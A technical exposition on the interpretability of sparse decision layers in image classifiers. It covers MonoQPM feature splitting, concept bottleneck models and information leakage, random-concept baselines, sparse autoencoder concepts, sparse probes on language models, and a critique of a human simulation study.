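QPM gives each class five features with equal weights. Fine-tuning can change these features, but they are still often polysemantic. Norrenbrock and colleagues argue that superposition is impossible in the final features, because the decision layer uses each one separately instead of decoding combinations. They attribute the remaining polysemanticity to training, which rewards a feature for being active on any of its classes. When those classes are many and varied, it is easier for the feature to learn several patterns and activate when any of them is present.

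### Splitting features by their earlier activity

Norrenbrock and colleagues built MonoQPM to separate these meanings in a finished QPM without retraining the extractor. If a feature activates for two different reasons, the earlier layers of the network should behave differently in the two cases. Those layers use ReLU, so at each position in the image every channel is either on (positive) or off (zero). MonoQPM uses these on-off patterns to split each feature:

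1. Collect the training images that belong to the feature's classes and that the model classifies correctly.
2. For every channel in the earlier layers, compute the share of positions at which it is on. These shares form a long code for the image.
3. Compress each code into a single number.
4. Fit one or more bell curves to these numbers. Each curve represents one meaning, which the paper calls a "concept".
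5. Assign each class to the concepts that its images fit.

The code leaves out the last layers because activity there increasingly reflects the class instead of the patterns that several classes share. The compression in step 3 first applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the codes vary most. The number of directions kept is set by the participation ratio, (Σσ)² / Σσ², where each σ measures the variation in one direction. The ratio is 10 if the codes vary equally in ten directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variation is in one direction. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the one direction that best separates the classes relative to the spread within each class.

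More curves always fit the numbers at least as well, so MonoQPM chooses how many to use with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra curves:

BIC = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L

Here m is the number of curves, n is the number of images, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curves. The number of curves with the lowest BIC is chosen. With 600 images, each additional curve adds about 19 to the penalty, so it has to raise ln L by about 10 to lower the BIC. Statisticians usually treat a BIC difference of 10 as very strong evidence, and the splits that MonoQPM makes typically lower the BIC by about 100.

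A class can belong to more than one concept. If a feature has two concepts, a class belongs to each one for which its images have an average probability of at least 25%. One bird feature split into a concept for white seabirds and another for sparrows. Images of the parakeet auklet had average probabilities of 66% and 34%, so that species belongs to both.

When classifying a new image, MonoQPM determines which concept is present by finding the class with the highest original QPM score among those that use the feature. It activates only that class's concepts and sets the others to the feature's resting value. If a gull has the highest score, for example, the feature no longer adds to the scores of sparrows. The model's top prediction always stays the same.

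This rule can mislead an engineer who is trying to explain an error. MonoQPM infers the gull pattern from the fact that QPM favoured a gull, without checking the image for that pattern. If QPM mistakes a sparrow for a gull, MonoQPM will give the gull concept as the reason, even if the sparrow pattern caused the activation. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a later version could use activity in the earlier layers to decide which concept is present.

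The clearest test uses CUBCars, which combines photographs of 200 bird species and 196 types of car. A feature used for both birds and cars almost certainly has at least two meanings. In three different networks, MonoQPM never put a bird and a car in the same concept, although no label marked a class as bird or car. In the unsplit ResNet-50 model, two classes that shared a feature were both birds or both cars only 62% of the time on average. A simple baseline, which divides each feature's classes into two groups with similar weights in the original dense layer, raised that figure to 93%.

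This is an easy test, because birds and cars differ in almost everything, including their surroundings. It shows that MonoQPM can separate very different subjects mixed in one feature, but not that it is right to separate one group of birds from another. For example, it split one feature into a concept for white water birds and another for birds resembling flycatchers. The feature may respond to a different property in each group, or to the eye in all of them, and the researchers say that one cannot tell which by looking at the images.

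Using MonoQPM, Norrenbrock and colleagues found more than two concepts per feature on average in every configuration they tried, and generally more when each feature was used for more classes. This supports the concern that limiting a model to few features makes each one harder to describe.

### Smaller prediction sets

Datasets such as ImageNet have no labels that show whether a split is correct, so the paper measures the split's benefit through conformal prediction. Conformal prediction returns a set of classes, as CHiQPM can, and uses held-out images to ensure that the set contains the right class at a chosen average rate, called the coverage. Smaller sets are more informative at the same coverage.

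On ImageNet, MonoQPM reached 88% coverage with prediction sets 66% the size of QPM's. This result uses adaptive prediction sets (APS), which add classes in order of probability until their total reaches a cut-off. APS is sensitive to small, stray activations. Suppose the top class has a probability of 90%, a hundred unlikely classes have 0.1% each, and the cut-off is 95%. The set must then include 50 of the unlikely classes. If splitting the features removes most of the unlikely classes' stray probability, the set becomes much smaller.

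The next table gives fuzziness, a related measure of how plausible the wrong classes remain across all levels of coverage. Lower values are better. The baseline is the one that splits every feature in two by grouping similar classes.

| Dataset | Concepts per feature, MonoQPM | QPM | Baseline | MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 2.58 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| Stanford Cars | 2.38 | 1.92 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
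| CUBCars | 2.64 | 3.82 | 2.71 | 2.69 |
| ImageNet | 4.93 | 20.46 | 17.03 | 16.45 |

Simply rescaling the model's confidence does not explain the gain. On CUB-2011, MonoQPM improved both APS and another type of prediction set, whereas dividing all the scores by a constant improves one and worsens the other.

An effect of class similarity is harder to rule out. MonoQPM removes a feature's contribution from classes that are unlike the predicted one, and such classes are usually wrong anyway, so sets might shrink even if the feature had only one meaning. By grouping similar classes alone, the baseline gets most of the improvement and does better than MonoQPM on Stanford Cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that this grouping favours the baseline's predictive performance. MonoQPM may have a milder form of the same advantage, because its compression step uses class labels. Splitting a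 feature that is known to have one meaning, and checking whether the sets still shrink, would be a useful control.

The method is also less effective on the Swin Transformer, an image network that does not use ReLU. On CUB-2011, its APS fuzziness fell from 1.56 to 1.38, but the other type of prediction set became slightly less efficient and the predicted probabilities fitted the true labels less well.

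Smaller sets suggest that the network treats two concepts differently, but they don't show that a person can understand either one. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose the measure partly because it does not depend on human concepts. A network may treat black and brown as unrelated patterns, while a person might group both as "dark". The paper includes no study with people, and some of its concepts would not help them much. For example, some concepts in aircraft photographs belong to a single class, so they could just be detectors for that class.

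Splitting also increases the number of things to describe. If the ImageNet model has 50 features with 4.93 concepts each, a person who wants to understand the whole model would have to study about 250 concepts.

### When two cues always appear together

MonoQPM can separate the meanings of a feature only if they occur in different images. Suppose that every training photograph of an Arctic fox shows it on snow, and that the "Arctic fox" class depends on one feature. The feature's activation of 2 on these photographs could have several causes:

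| What the feature responds to | Fox on snow | Fox on grass | Snow without a fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fox | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The snow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Either one, adding up | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the two together | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the feature adds 1 to the fox score for every training photograph of a fox, whichever row is true. If the fox and the snow always appear together in the training data, all four versions of the feature produce the same activations, and the solver fits the same weight. If other classes contain snow, the fitted weight may differ between versions, but it is still a single number that multiplies the whole activation, so it can't show how much of that activation comes from the animal and how much from the background.

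Cues that always appear together, such as foxes and snow, are the case that matters most for finding spurious correlations, and a sparser layer does not make them easier to tell apart. The engineer may have only one feature to examine and still not know whether the classifier recognizes foxes or snow. MonoQPM would not help either, because it has no basis for splitting images that all contain both cues into two clusters.

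The descriptive tools can also fail here because the strongest images all show a fox on snow, and either cue could be activating the feature. To address this, Wong and colleagues showed annotators images from two classes that share a feature. If the other class were "ski slope", the common pattern would probably be snow. But this only works if another class uses the feature and its images contain just one of the cues.

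LIME does better in some cases because it can hide the fox and the snow separately. If only the fox matters, the fox gets a coefficient of 2 and the snow gets zero. But LIME's regression treats the effects of different patches as additive. When LIME samples all four combinations of visible and hidden cues equally often, the fox and the snow each get a coefficient of 1 in both of the last two rows of the table. The two features therefore get the same explanation, even though only one of them would respond to an empty snowfield. Hiding part of a photograph also creates an unnatural image, on which the feature may behave differently.

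A more direct test is to measure the feature's activation on photographs of a fox without snow and of snow without a fox. An engineer has to find or make these photographs because the training data lacks them.

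## Replacing raw features with named concepts or dictionary features

An engineer who cannot tell what a deep feature responds to can insert a layer between the extractor and the sparse decision layer. This layer converts the raw features into scores for named concepts, such as "black mask across the eyes", and each class then depends on a few of those scores. The names make each class's list of inputs much easier to read, but a score can carry information unrelated to its name. This also creates a new classifier, which may not rely on the same information as the original network.

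### Concept bottleneck models

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave this design the name "concept bottleneck model" in 2020. In the usual version, the new layer takes the extractor's d features and computes k concept scores, each a weighted sum of all the features. The decision layer then computes the class scores from the concept scores alone:

g = Vf
s = Wg + b

Here f is the list of features, g the list of concept scores and s the list of class scores. V has one row of d weights for each concept, and W has one row of k weights for each class.

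The original method needs images in which people have marked the concepts. Labeling them takes a lot of work, because each additional concept requires another label for every image. One dataset with such labels is CUB-2011, a collection of bird photographs labeled for 312 attributes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) found that 72 of 123 papers published on concept bottleneck models since 2020 used it.

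Label-free versions get their concepts from other models. In the label-free concept bottleneck model (LF-CBM), published by Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues in 2023, a language model lists visual features of each class, and CLIP scores how well each training image matches each one. The concept layer learns to predict those scores from the extractor's features. Glm-saga then fits a sparse decision layer to the concept layer's outputs, as it would to raw features.

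Some of the phrases in LF-CBM do not describe anything visible, such as "loud music", and some of its concept scores do not match the image. *VLG-CBM* therefore replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for whatever a phrase describes and draws a box around it. Its procedure has four steps:

1. A language model proposes concepts for each class.
2. The detector looks for a class's concepts in the training images of that class. The researchers discard boxes with low confidence and drop any concept that the detector never finds.
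3. The concept layer learns to predict which concepts are present, using both whole images and crops around the boxes.
4. Glm-saga fits a sparse decision layer to the standardized concept scores.

### Information leakage

A concept score is a graded number, whereas the concept itself is usually either present or absent. The decision layer can therefore use information in the score beyond whether the concept is present, which is called information leakage. Suppose two equally common species both have a red breast, but the score for "red breast" is 0.9 for one and 0.7 for the other. The decision layer can tell them apart by their scores, even though knowing that a bird has a red breast would not help.

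Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define its amount as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the class, c the true presence or absence of the concepts, and ĉ the predicted scores. H measures the remaining uncertainty about the class in bits. In the example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the score removes it, so the leakage is one bit. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, because the extra information concerns the class. It distinguishes it from inter-concept leakage, in which one concept's score carries extra information about another concept.

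Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would remove the leakage in this example. Ragkousis and Parbhoo call a model with rounded scores "hard" and one with graded scores "soft". Their method first builds a decision tree from rounded scores, then allows graded scores only in branches where the rounded scores cannot separate the classes any further. An engineer can then see which decisions depend on leakage.

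Skirzyński and colleagues showed how much a model can depend on it. They generated pictures of two types of robots, using a known rule that determines the type from the body parts. An LF-CBM trained on concept labels from CLIP was 71.9% accurate. Correcting its concepts with the true labels lowered accuracy to 53.6%, little better than chance.

Replacing the scores with the model's own answers, rounded to 0 or 1, lowered accuracy by a similar amount. None of the answers had changed, so the model must have depended on the graded values. Corrections did help a standard concept bottleneck model trained with accurate labels for the concepts in the rule, raising its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

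An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage more likely. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Marton Havasi and colleagues showing that leaving out relevant concepts can greatly increase leakage. If the listed concepts cannot separate two classes, training can improve accuracy only by encoding the missing information in the concept scores.

### Why random concepts can work

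In 2023, An Yan and colleagues found that randomly chosen concepts could be nearly as accurate as carefully chosen ones if there were enough of them. *VLG-CBM* explains this with a theorem about a concept layer whose weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution, so its concepts have no meaning. The theorem addresses how well a linear layer on top can approximate a class score computed directly from the features.

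Let w be the weights of the original class score. E(k) is the average squared error of the best imitation that uses k random concepts, and it satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² if k < d
E(k) = 0 if k ≥ d

Here λ_max is the variance of the features along the direction in which they vary most. Suppose there are 512 features, λ_max is 4 and ‖w‖² is 1. The error is then at most 3 with 128 random concepts, at most 1 with 384, and zero with 512.

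The bound follows from the geometry. Each concept is a direction in a d-dimensional space, and the decision layer can build any weights in the span of these directions. The span of k random directions contains, on average, a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. With d random directions, the span is almost certainly the whole space, so the decision layer can rebuild w exactly.

Suppose a model has two features, f₁ and f₂, and the concept "pizza" has the score 2f₁ + f₂ while "umbrella" has the score f₁ − f₂. Adding the two scores gives 3f₁, and weighting them differently can give any other linear combination of f₁ and f₂. A class score that depends only on f₁ will therefore appear to depend equally on pizza and umbrella when written in terms of these concepts.

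The second part of the theorem does not depend on the directions being random. Any d concept directions preserve all the information as long as none is a linear combination of the others, including directions for trained concepts with sensible names. The ImageNet model of De Santis and colleagues, described below, computes 2,648 concept scores from 2,048 features, so a dense decision layer could probably reproduce the original network's scores exactly, regardless of the concepts' names.

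A sparse decision layer prevents this exact reconstruction. If a class can use only five concepts, its weights must lie in the span of those concepts' five directions. Projecting w onto the span of five random directions chosen in advance would preserve, on average, only 5/512 (about 1%) of its squared length.

However, the solver selects its directions while fitting the classifier. With 512 concepts, there are about 288 billion possible sets of five for each class, and some will suit the class much better than average. The classifier also only has to give the right class the highest score, not reproduce the original score. Sparsity therefore reduces the leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

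*Concept Flow Models* (2026) also makes leakage harder, by splitting the classification into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own concepts. To keep all its classes separable, a model then needs about d random concepts at each of the m decision points, or about m times as many in total.

### Counting concepts per class and per decision

*VLG-CBM* recommends comparing models at the same "number of effective concepts" (NEC), because adding concepts can raise accuracy through leakage alone. NEC is the number of features per class when the features are concepts.

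De Santis and colleagues object that NEC limits the total number of concepts a model with few classes can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the limit is 15, which may be too few if a class varies a lot. ImageNet's pineapple class, for example, includes both peeled fruit and plants in a field.

Their alternative, the "number of contributing concepts" (NCC), counts concepts separately for each decision. For each image and class, a concept's contribution is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign. NCC counts how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach a set share of the total, usually 95%, and averages this count over all images and classes.

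The following example shows the contributions to the "pineapple" score for two photographs. The class has six non-zero weights.

| Concept | Pineapple in a field | Peeled pineapple |
|---|---|---|
| Spiky leaves | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Rough brown skin | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| Bare soil | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Yellow flesh | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| Cut rings | 0.03 | 1.80 |
| Kitchen knife | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Total | 6.00 | 6.00 |

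This class has an NEC of 6. For NCC, the threshold is 95% of the total, or 5.70. Three concepts are enough to reach it in the first photograph (5.90) and two in the second (5.80), so the average is 2.5. If the threshold were 100%, both photographs would need all six concepts and NCC would equal NEC.

The two measures give similar models when there are many classes. At a value of 5, the bird model of De Santis and colleagues uses 271 different concepts under NCC and 253 under NEC. The difference matters more for their skin-lesion model, which has only seven classes. That model uses 47 concepts and reaches 72.75% accuracy under NCC, compared with 29 concepts and 69.38% under NEC.

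The extra accuracy has a drawback, because the concepts that NCC leaves out still affect the score and can decide a close prediction. Suppose the contributions to a class add up to 6.0 in absolute size and the class scores 0.2 higher than the runner-up. The 5% that NCC leaves out can be as much as 0.3, which is enough to reverse the result.

### Accuracy with five concepts per class

*VLG-CBM* reports accuracy at an NEC of 5 for its own model, LF-CBM and a concept layer with random weights. The results cover features from CLIP's image network and from ordinary classifiers.

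| Dataset | Features | Random concepts (%) | LF-CBM (%) | VLG-CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| CUB-2011 | CLIP | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| CUB-2011 | ResNet-18 | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |

*VLG-CBM* concludes that limiting NEC to 5 controls leakage, because the accuracy of random concepts drops. That is a fair reading of most of the results, but not of bird classification on ResNet-18 features, where random concepts were 15 points more accurate than LF-CBM and came within 7 points of VLG-CBM.

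Neural collapse may explain the exception. The ResNet-18 had learned to classify birds, so photographs of the same species may have had nearly identical features. Even a random direction would then give them nearly the same score, and five such scores could be enough to identify the species. CLIP did not learn from species labels, and five random concepts reached only 25.37% on its features. The two networks differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

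Random concepts also benefit more from a higher number of effective concepts (NEC). On ImageNet with ResNet-50 features, their accuracy was 41.49% at an NEC of 5 but averaged 61.97% over six levels from 5 to 30. A concept model's accuracy therefore means little without the random baseline at the same sparsity.

Another experiment tested whether a concept model's five heaviest weights for each class are enough to explain its decisions. Deleting all the other weights changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions on CUB-2011, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of LM4CV's. It changed only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's, as expected, because that model's layer already averaged five weights per class. Models with named features still need a sparse layer, because the heaviest weights of a less sparse concept model can be as misleading as those of a dense layer on raw features.

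### Class detectors with concept names

VLG-CBM's accuracy is high because its concept labels carry information about the class. Its detector looks for a concept only in images of the classes for which the language model proposed it. If the language model suggests "red beak" only for the cardinal, every other bird with a red beak is labeled as not having one. The concept layer then learns to detect cardinals, but the engineer sees its output labeled "red beak".

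De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with nonsense phrases such as "bird pizza". The model still came close to the original network's accuracy on CUB-2011, with an NCC of only about 1.5. Accuracy therefore depended little on the meaning of the concepts or the limit on their number.

When the detector then searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell considerably for both real and random concepts. Real concepts gave only slightly higher accuracy than random ones when the model used few of them. NEC and NCC cannot detect this kind of leakage, because a model made of class detectors needs very few concepts.

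This result also suggests another explanation for why VLG-CBM's accuracy on birds hardly depends on the number of concepts. The accuracy was 75.79% at an NEC of 5 and averaged 75.82% over the six levels. *VLG-CBM* presents this stability as an advantage, but we would also expect it from a set of class detectors.

### Concepts from the network itself

A language model without access to the network can generate concepts that the network did not learn. De Santis and colleagues avoid this by taking concepts from the network's own features, and call the result a mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM).

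Their first step is to train a sparse autoencoder on those features. An encoder computes how strongly each entry in the learned dictionary is active, and a decoder rebuilds the features from the active entries:

h = ReLU(E(f − b) + e)
f̂ = Dh + b

Here h holds one activation per dictionary entry, E and D are weight matrices, and b and e are biases. Training minimizes the squared difference between f and f̂ plus an L1 penalty on the activations. For ImageNet, the dictionary has 8,192 entries, four times the number of features, and about 39 are active for an average image. The dictionary is meant to separate polysemantic features into entries with one meaning each.

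The rest of the procedure turns the dictionary into concepts:

1. Remove entries that are rarely or never active. De Santis and colleagues set the cut-off so that this has little effect on the network's performance. On ImageNet, the remaining entries preserve 96.6% of its accuracy.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a model that accepts both images and text, ten images that strongly activate an entry and ten that do not. Half of the inactive images are chosen for their similarity to the active ones. GPT-4.1 writes a short description, which must not be a class name.
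3. Merge descriptions that mean practically the same thing. This leaves 278 concepts for the birds, 73 for the skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.
4. Have GPT-4.1 mark whether each concept is present in up to 1,000 images, about half of which activate the entry. The selection is balanced across classes, so that a concept does not become tied to one class as in VLG-CBM.
5. Train a new concept layer on these labels, then fit a sparse decision layer to its scores with glm-saga.

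De Santis and colleagues trained a new concept layer rather than fitting the decision layer directly to the dictionary activations, because an entry's name is only a hypothesis about what the entry does, and such hypotheses are hard to verify. The concept layer learns from images that GPT-4.1 has labelled with the names, so its scores should match the name even if the entry does something else. This weakens the link to the original network, because the decision layer no longer uses the entry itself.

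The labels are far from perfect. On 293 bird attributes that people had labelled, GPT-4.1 agreed with the people 69% of the time when it saw 25 images in a grid, as in M-CBM. It agreed 74% of the time when it saw one image at a time, but this would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels, each of which came from a single non-expert.

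The concept layer predicts GPT-4.1's labels fairly well on test images. For ImageNet, it scores an image with the concept above one without it 89% of the time. This shows that the labels are consistent enough to learn but, as De Santis and colleagues point out, not that the concepts are right. The test is also easier than ordinary use, because the active images come from the top of the entry's range.

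### What M-CBM gains in accuracy

The next table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5. The version of VLG-CBM used here searches every image for every concept, which would have taken about 300 GPU-days on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Original network (%) | LF-CBM (%) | VLG-CBM, all images (%) | M-CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 76.67 | 58.08 | 69.12 | 73.70 |
| ISIC 2018 (skin lesions) | 79.37 | 61.44 | 64.55 | 72.75 |
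| ImageNet | 76.15 | 62.20 | — | 72.18 |

Leakage probably contributes to these results. When De Santis and colleagues replaced M-CBM's bird concepts with random words, the real concepts did clearly better at an NCC of 3 to 5, although the random words still scored well above chance. From an NCC of about 10 upwards, random words did about as well, so the names matter only when the lists are short.

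Accuracy also depends on the quality of the labels. Replacing GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, an open model, lowered accuracy at an NCC of 5 by 2.3 points on birds and 15.4 points on ImageNet. InternVL3.5 wrote more generic descriptions, so more of them merged, leaving the ImageNet model with 1,768 concepts. De Santis and colleagues suggest that the loss was smaller on birds because separating the species may take so little information that leakage can make up for poor concepts.

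M-CBM also does much better than a sparse layer on the raw features. It reached 71.23% on ImageNet with a frozen extractor and an average of five concepts per class. Norrenbrock and colleagues reached 62.2% with five raw features per class, using a ResNet-50 of almost the same accuracy.

Most of this gain must come from the concept layer, which can mix all 2,048 features into each concept. It has about 5.4 million weights, over two and a half times as many as the dense decision layer that the sparse one replaces, and it has no sparsity penalty. The engineer reads five named concepts for each class, but each concept is computed as a weighted sum of 2,048 features that nobody reads. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the concepts "remains a black-box".

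Random concepts scored 41.49% on ImageNet at the same sparsity, compared with 62.2% for raw features, so mixing features does not help by itself. Raw features evidently work better than arbitrary mixtures when only a few can be used, and trained concepts work better still.

### Using dictionary entries directly

The DN-CBM model uses the activations of a sparse autoencoder as its concept scores. It names each dictionary entry after the word whose CLIP vector is closest to the entry's direction, so it works only with CLIP. It reached 60.23% accuracy on ImageNet at an NCC of 5. Some of the names are unhelpful. For one bird photograph, the strongest concepts included "kramer", "field" and "flea".

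Dictionary entries also depend partly on chance. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce substantially different dictionaries. A concept can be split among several entries, mixed with other concepts or missing. The elastic net's choice among overlapping features adds more chance, so an engineer who retrained the autoencoder and refitted the elastic net could get a noticeably different list of features for the same class.

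Stępień and colleagues use class labels to guide the dictionary. During training, entries compete for classes, with a limit on how many each can be assigned, and the autoencoder learns to activate entries assigned to the image's class. This makes entries easier to match to classes, which is useful for removing a class from a model. It is less useful for explaining a class, because an entry assigned to only one class simply detects that class.

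Another option is to train the whole network with sparse features from the start, so that no separate dictionary has to approximate them. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) widened CLIP's final layer to 55,296 features and set negative values to zero. Only 0.66% of the features, about 365, are active for an average image. The network classified 77.1% of ImageNet images correctly by matching them to class names, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP of the same design. Adding an autoencoder to a smaller, already trained CLIP lowered its accuracy from 68.8% to 67.5%.

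In *Sparse CLIP*, an engineer examines the same features that the network uses. But the method requires training CLIP from scratch on 2.2 billion captioned images. Although few features are active for each image, getting a short list of features for each class would still require a sparse decision layer.

### Sparse classifiers on language models

Researchers have compared raw and dictionary features most thoroughly in language models. A language model computes a feature vector for every token (a word or part of one). A probe is a simple classifier on these vectors that tests whether they contain a given piece of information. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used sparse probes, which use at most k neurons, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). For a yes-or-no question, k corresponds to the number of features per class.

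In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues adapted the method to compare dictionary entries with the original activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) follows the same procedure and describes it step by step. It covers 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, factual recall and the language of a text:

1. Compute each feature's average activation on the positive and on the negative training examples.
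2. Rank the features by the size of the difference between the two averages, and keep the top k.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k features, choosing the penalty on held-out examples.

This selection is cruder than glm-saga's because it ranks each feature separately, so it can spend two of the k places on near-copies.

Kantamneni and colleagues worked mainly with Google's language model Gemma-2-9B and repeated the study on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. According to Qin and colleagues, the study found that probes on dictionary entries had no consistent overall advantage over probes on the original activations.

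The choice of baseline strongly affected the comparison. A probe on dictionary entries can use each entry's highest activation across all the tokens in a text, while a simple dense probe uses only the last token's vector and can miss something that appeared earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that the apparent advantage of the dictionary entries shrank when the dense probes also combined vectors from the whole text, using learned weights for the tokens.

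Other researchers have reported good results for classifiers trained on dictionary features. The survey argues that the findings need not conflict, because the studies differ in their features, baselines and ways of combining tokens. It warns against attributing the disagreement to any one of these differences.

Dictionaries also do worse than probes on synthetic data, where the true features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from a known set of features and tests how well each method detects them. Its score, F1, combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences detected, and 1 is perfect. Linear probes averaged 0.974 and the best autoencoder about 0.88. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labels, but their success shows that the information could be extracted linearly and that the autoencoders did not fully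 isolate it.

Sometimes no single dictionary entry captures information that a dense linear probe can find. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a network for physics data in which such a probe predicted errors in a particle's reconstructed direction. The probe ranked a positive example above a negative one 92.5% of the time, but no single dictionary entry passed the researchers' tests for the same property.

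This matters for debugging because a fault can depend on something that the dictionary does not isolate. A sparse layer on dictionary entries would then either miss the fault or spread it over several entries whose names don't describe it. But dictionary entries would still be worth using for an engineer who wants a short list if five of them predicted a class better than five neurons, even if a dense probe on 2,000 neurons did better still.

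### Readable names and the original network

Named concepts can make a questionable decision easy to spot. For one ImageNet photograph of a bridegroom, M-CBM's largest contribution came from the concept "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet" (+4.07), while the man's jacket, shirt and tie ranked third (+1.62). With raw features, an engineer would have needed to study sets of images to notice that the model recognizes a groom largely by the bride next to him.

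The original network may not do the same. M-CBM's concept came from that network's features, so the network probably represents brides in some form, but its decision layer may give them much less weight. To find out, the engineer would have to test the original network on photographs of grooms without brides. M-CBM also differs more from the original network than a sparse layer on raw features does, because it replaces the features as well as the weights.

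Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models classify images in the same way. The original ImageNet network is right on about 76% of images and M-CBM on about 72%, so from these figures alone, the two could disagree on anywhere from 4% to 52% of images. De Santis and colleagues describe M-CBM as an "interpretable approximation" of the original network. The natural test of that description is how often the two models make the same mistakes, which accuracy does not measure.

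Pruning and naming the dictionary entries can also hide faults. Removing rarely active entries hardly changes average accuracy, but one of them may be responsible for an error in a small subgroup. And if an entry is a detector for one class, GPT-4.1 may describe what that class looks like, which makes the detector seem like a plausible concept.

For diagnosing a network that will stay in service, a sparse layer on its raw features is therefore the safer choice, though it is harder to read. Named concepts, like fine-tuned features, suit engineers who can deploy the new model instead of the original. Those using named concepts should still retrain the model with random words as concepts. If accuracy hardly changes, the names explain little about the model's decisions.

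## Can people predict a model from its sparse layer?

In 2021, Wong and colleagues showed people five features from a classifier's decision layer and asked which of three images the model would rate highest for a hidden class. The pooled answers were right 63% of the time with a sparse layer and close to chance with a dense one. But this test was easier than predicting a model's decisions, and other experiments have found that people who can predict a model may still miss its mistakes.

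### The 2021 simulation study

A simulation study tests whether people who see an explanation can work out what the model will do. Wong and colleagues ran theirs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used the adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose sparse layer has 57.65% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 39 features per class. For each of 100 randomly chosen classes, they made ten tasks with the dense layer and ten with the sparse one, or 2,000 in total. Each task took four steps:

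1. Find the features whose weight for the class is more than 5% of the largest weight, and pick five of them at random.
2. Show a visualization of each feature, with its weight on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Rank the test images by the probability the model gives to the class. Pick one image from the top 0.01%, one from between the 98th and 99th percentiles, and one from between the 90th and 95th.
4. Ask which image best matches the five patterns, and how confident the person is.

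The correct answer was the image with the highest probability. Annotators never saw the class name, so they could not look for a snorkel, for example. Five people did each task, and each earned four cents.

Wong and colleagues removed blank answers, along with everyone who left more than 80% of their tasks blank, and kept only tasks with at least two answers. They then took a majority vote on each task, giving more weight to confident answers. Guessing would score 33.3%.

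| Tasks | Dense layer (%) | Sparse layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 35.61 ± 3.09 | 63.02 ± 3.02 |
| Right image belongs to the hidden class | 44.02 ± 5.02 | 72.22 ± 4.74 |
| Right image belongs to another class | 30.64 ± 3.65 | 57.33 ± 4.00 |

The breakdown helps rule out a shortcut. Someone who sees feathers in the visualizations could guess that the class is a bird and pick the bird without thinking about the model. This shortcut should work best when the correct image shows the hidden class, yet the sparse layer's advantage is nearly the same in both rows (28 and 27 points). The shortcut might still work for some images from other classes, because the model gave them a high probability for the hidden class and many of them probably resemble it.

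The breakdown implies that only about 38% of the right images belonged to the hidden class. We would expect most of them to, because the top 0.01% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images is about five images, and each class has 50. The paper does not explain why so few did.

### What the 63% measures

The 63% is the accuracy of groups of annotators, and a typical individual probably did worse. If five people answer independently and the most popular image wins, individuals who are right 51% of the time produce a vote that is right about 63% of the time. For individuals who are right 35% of the time, the vote is right 36% of the time, which is the dense layer's result. Voting would then widen a 16-point gap between individuals to 27 points. But people often make the same mistakes, which makes voting less effective, so individual accuracy with the sparse layer could be anywhere from about 51%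 to 63%.

The margins of error are also somewhat too small. They match the usual 95% interval for 900 to 1,000 independent tasks, but these tasks were not independent, because they came in groups of ten about the same class and some classes are easier than others. This barely weakens the main result, because the gap between the layers is so large.

A more serious problem is that five features are about 13% of the 39 that the sparse layer uses for an average class, but only 0.24% of the dense layer's 2,048. (The dense share is higher if only eligible features are counted, because the rule about 5% of the largest weight excludes some.) With only the ten heaviest features per class, this network's dense layer has less than half its usual accuracy. Five features chosen at random would usually reveal even less, so annotators could have failed with the dense layer even if they had understood every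 picture.

A computer could distinguish between the two explanations by adding up the contributions of the same five features for each of the three images and picking the image with the highest total. If it also did badly on the dense layer, that would mean the five features contained too little information, whereas if it did well where people failed, the features were hard to read. Wong and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

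Their result still matters to an engineer who has time to look at only five features, who will learn more from them about a sparse layer than about a dense one. But it does not show that the sparse layer's features are themselves easier to understand.

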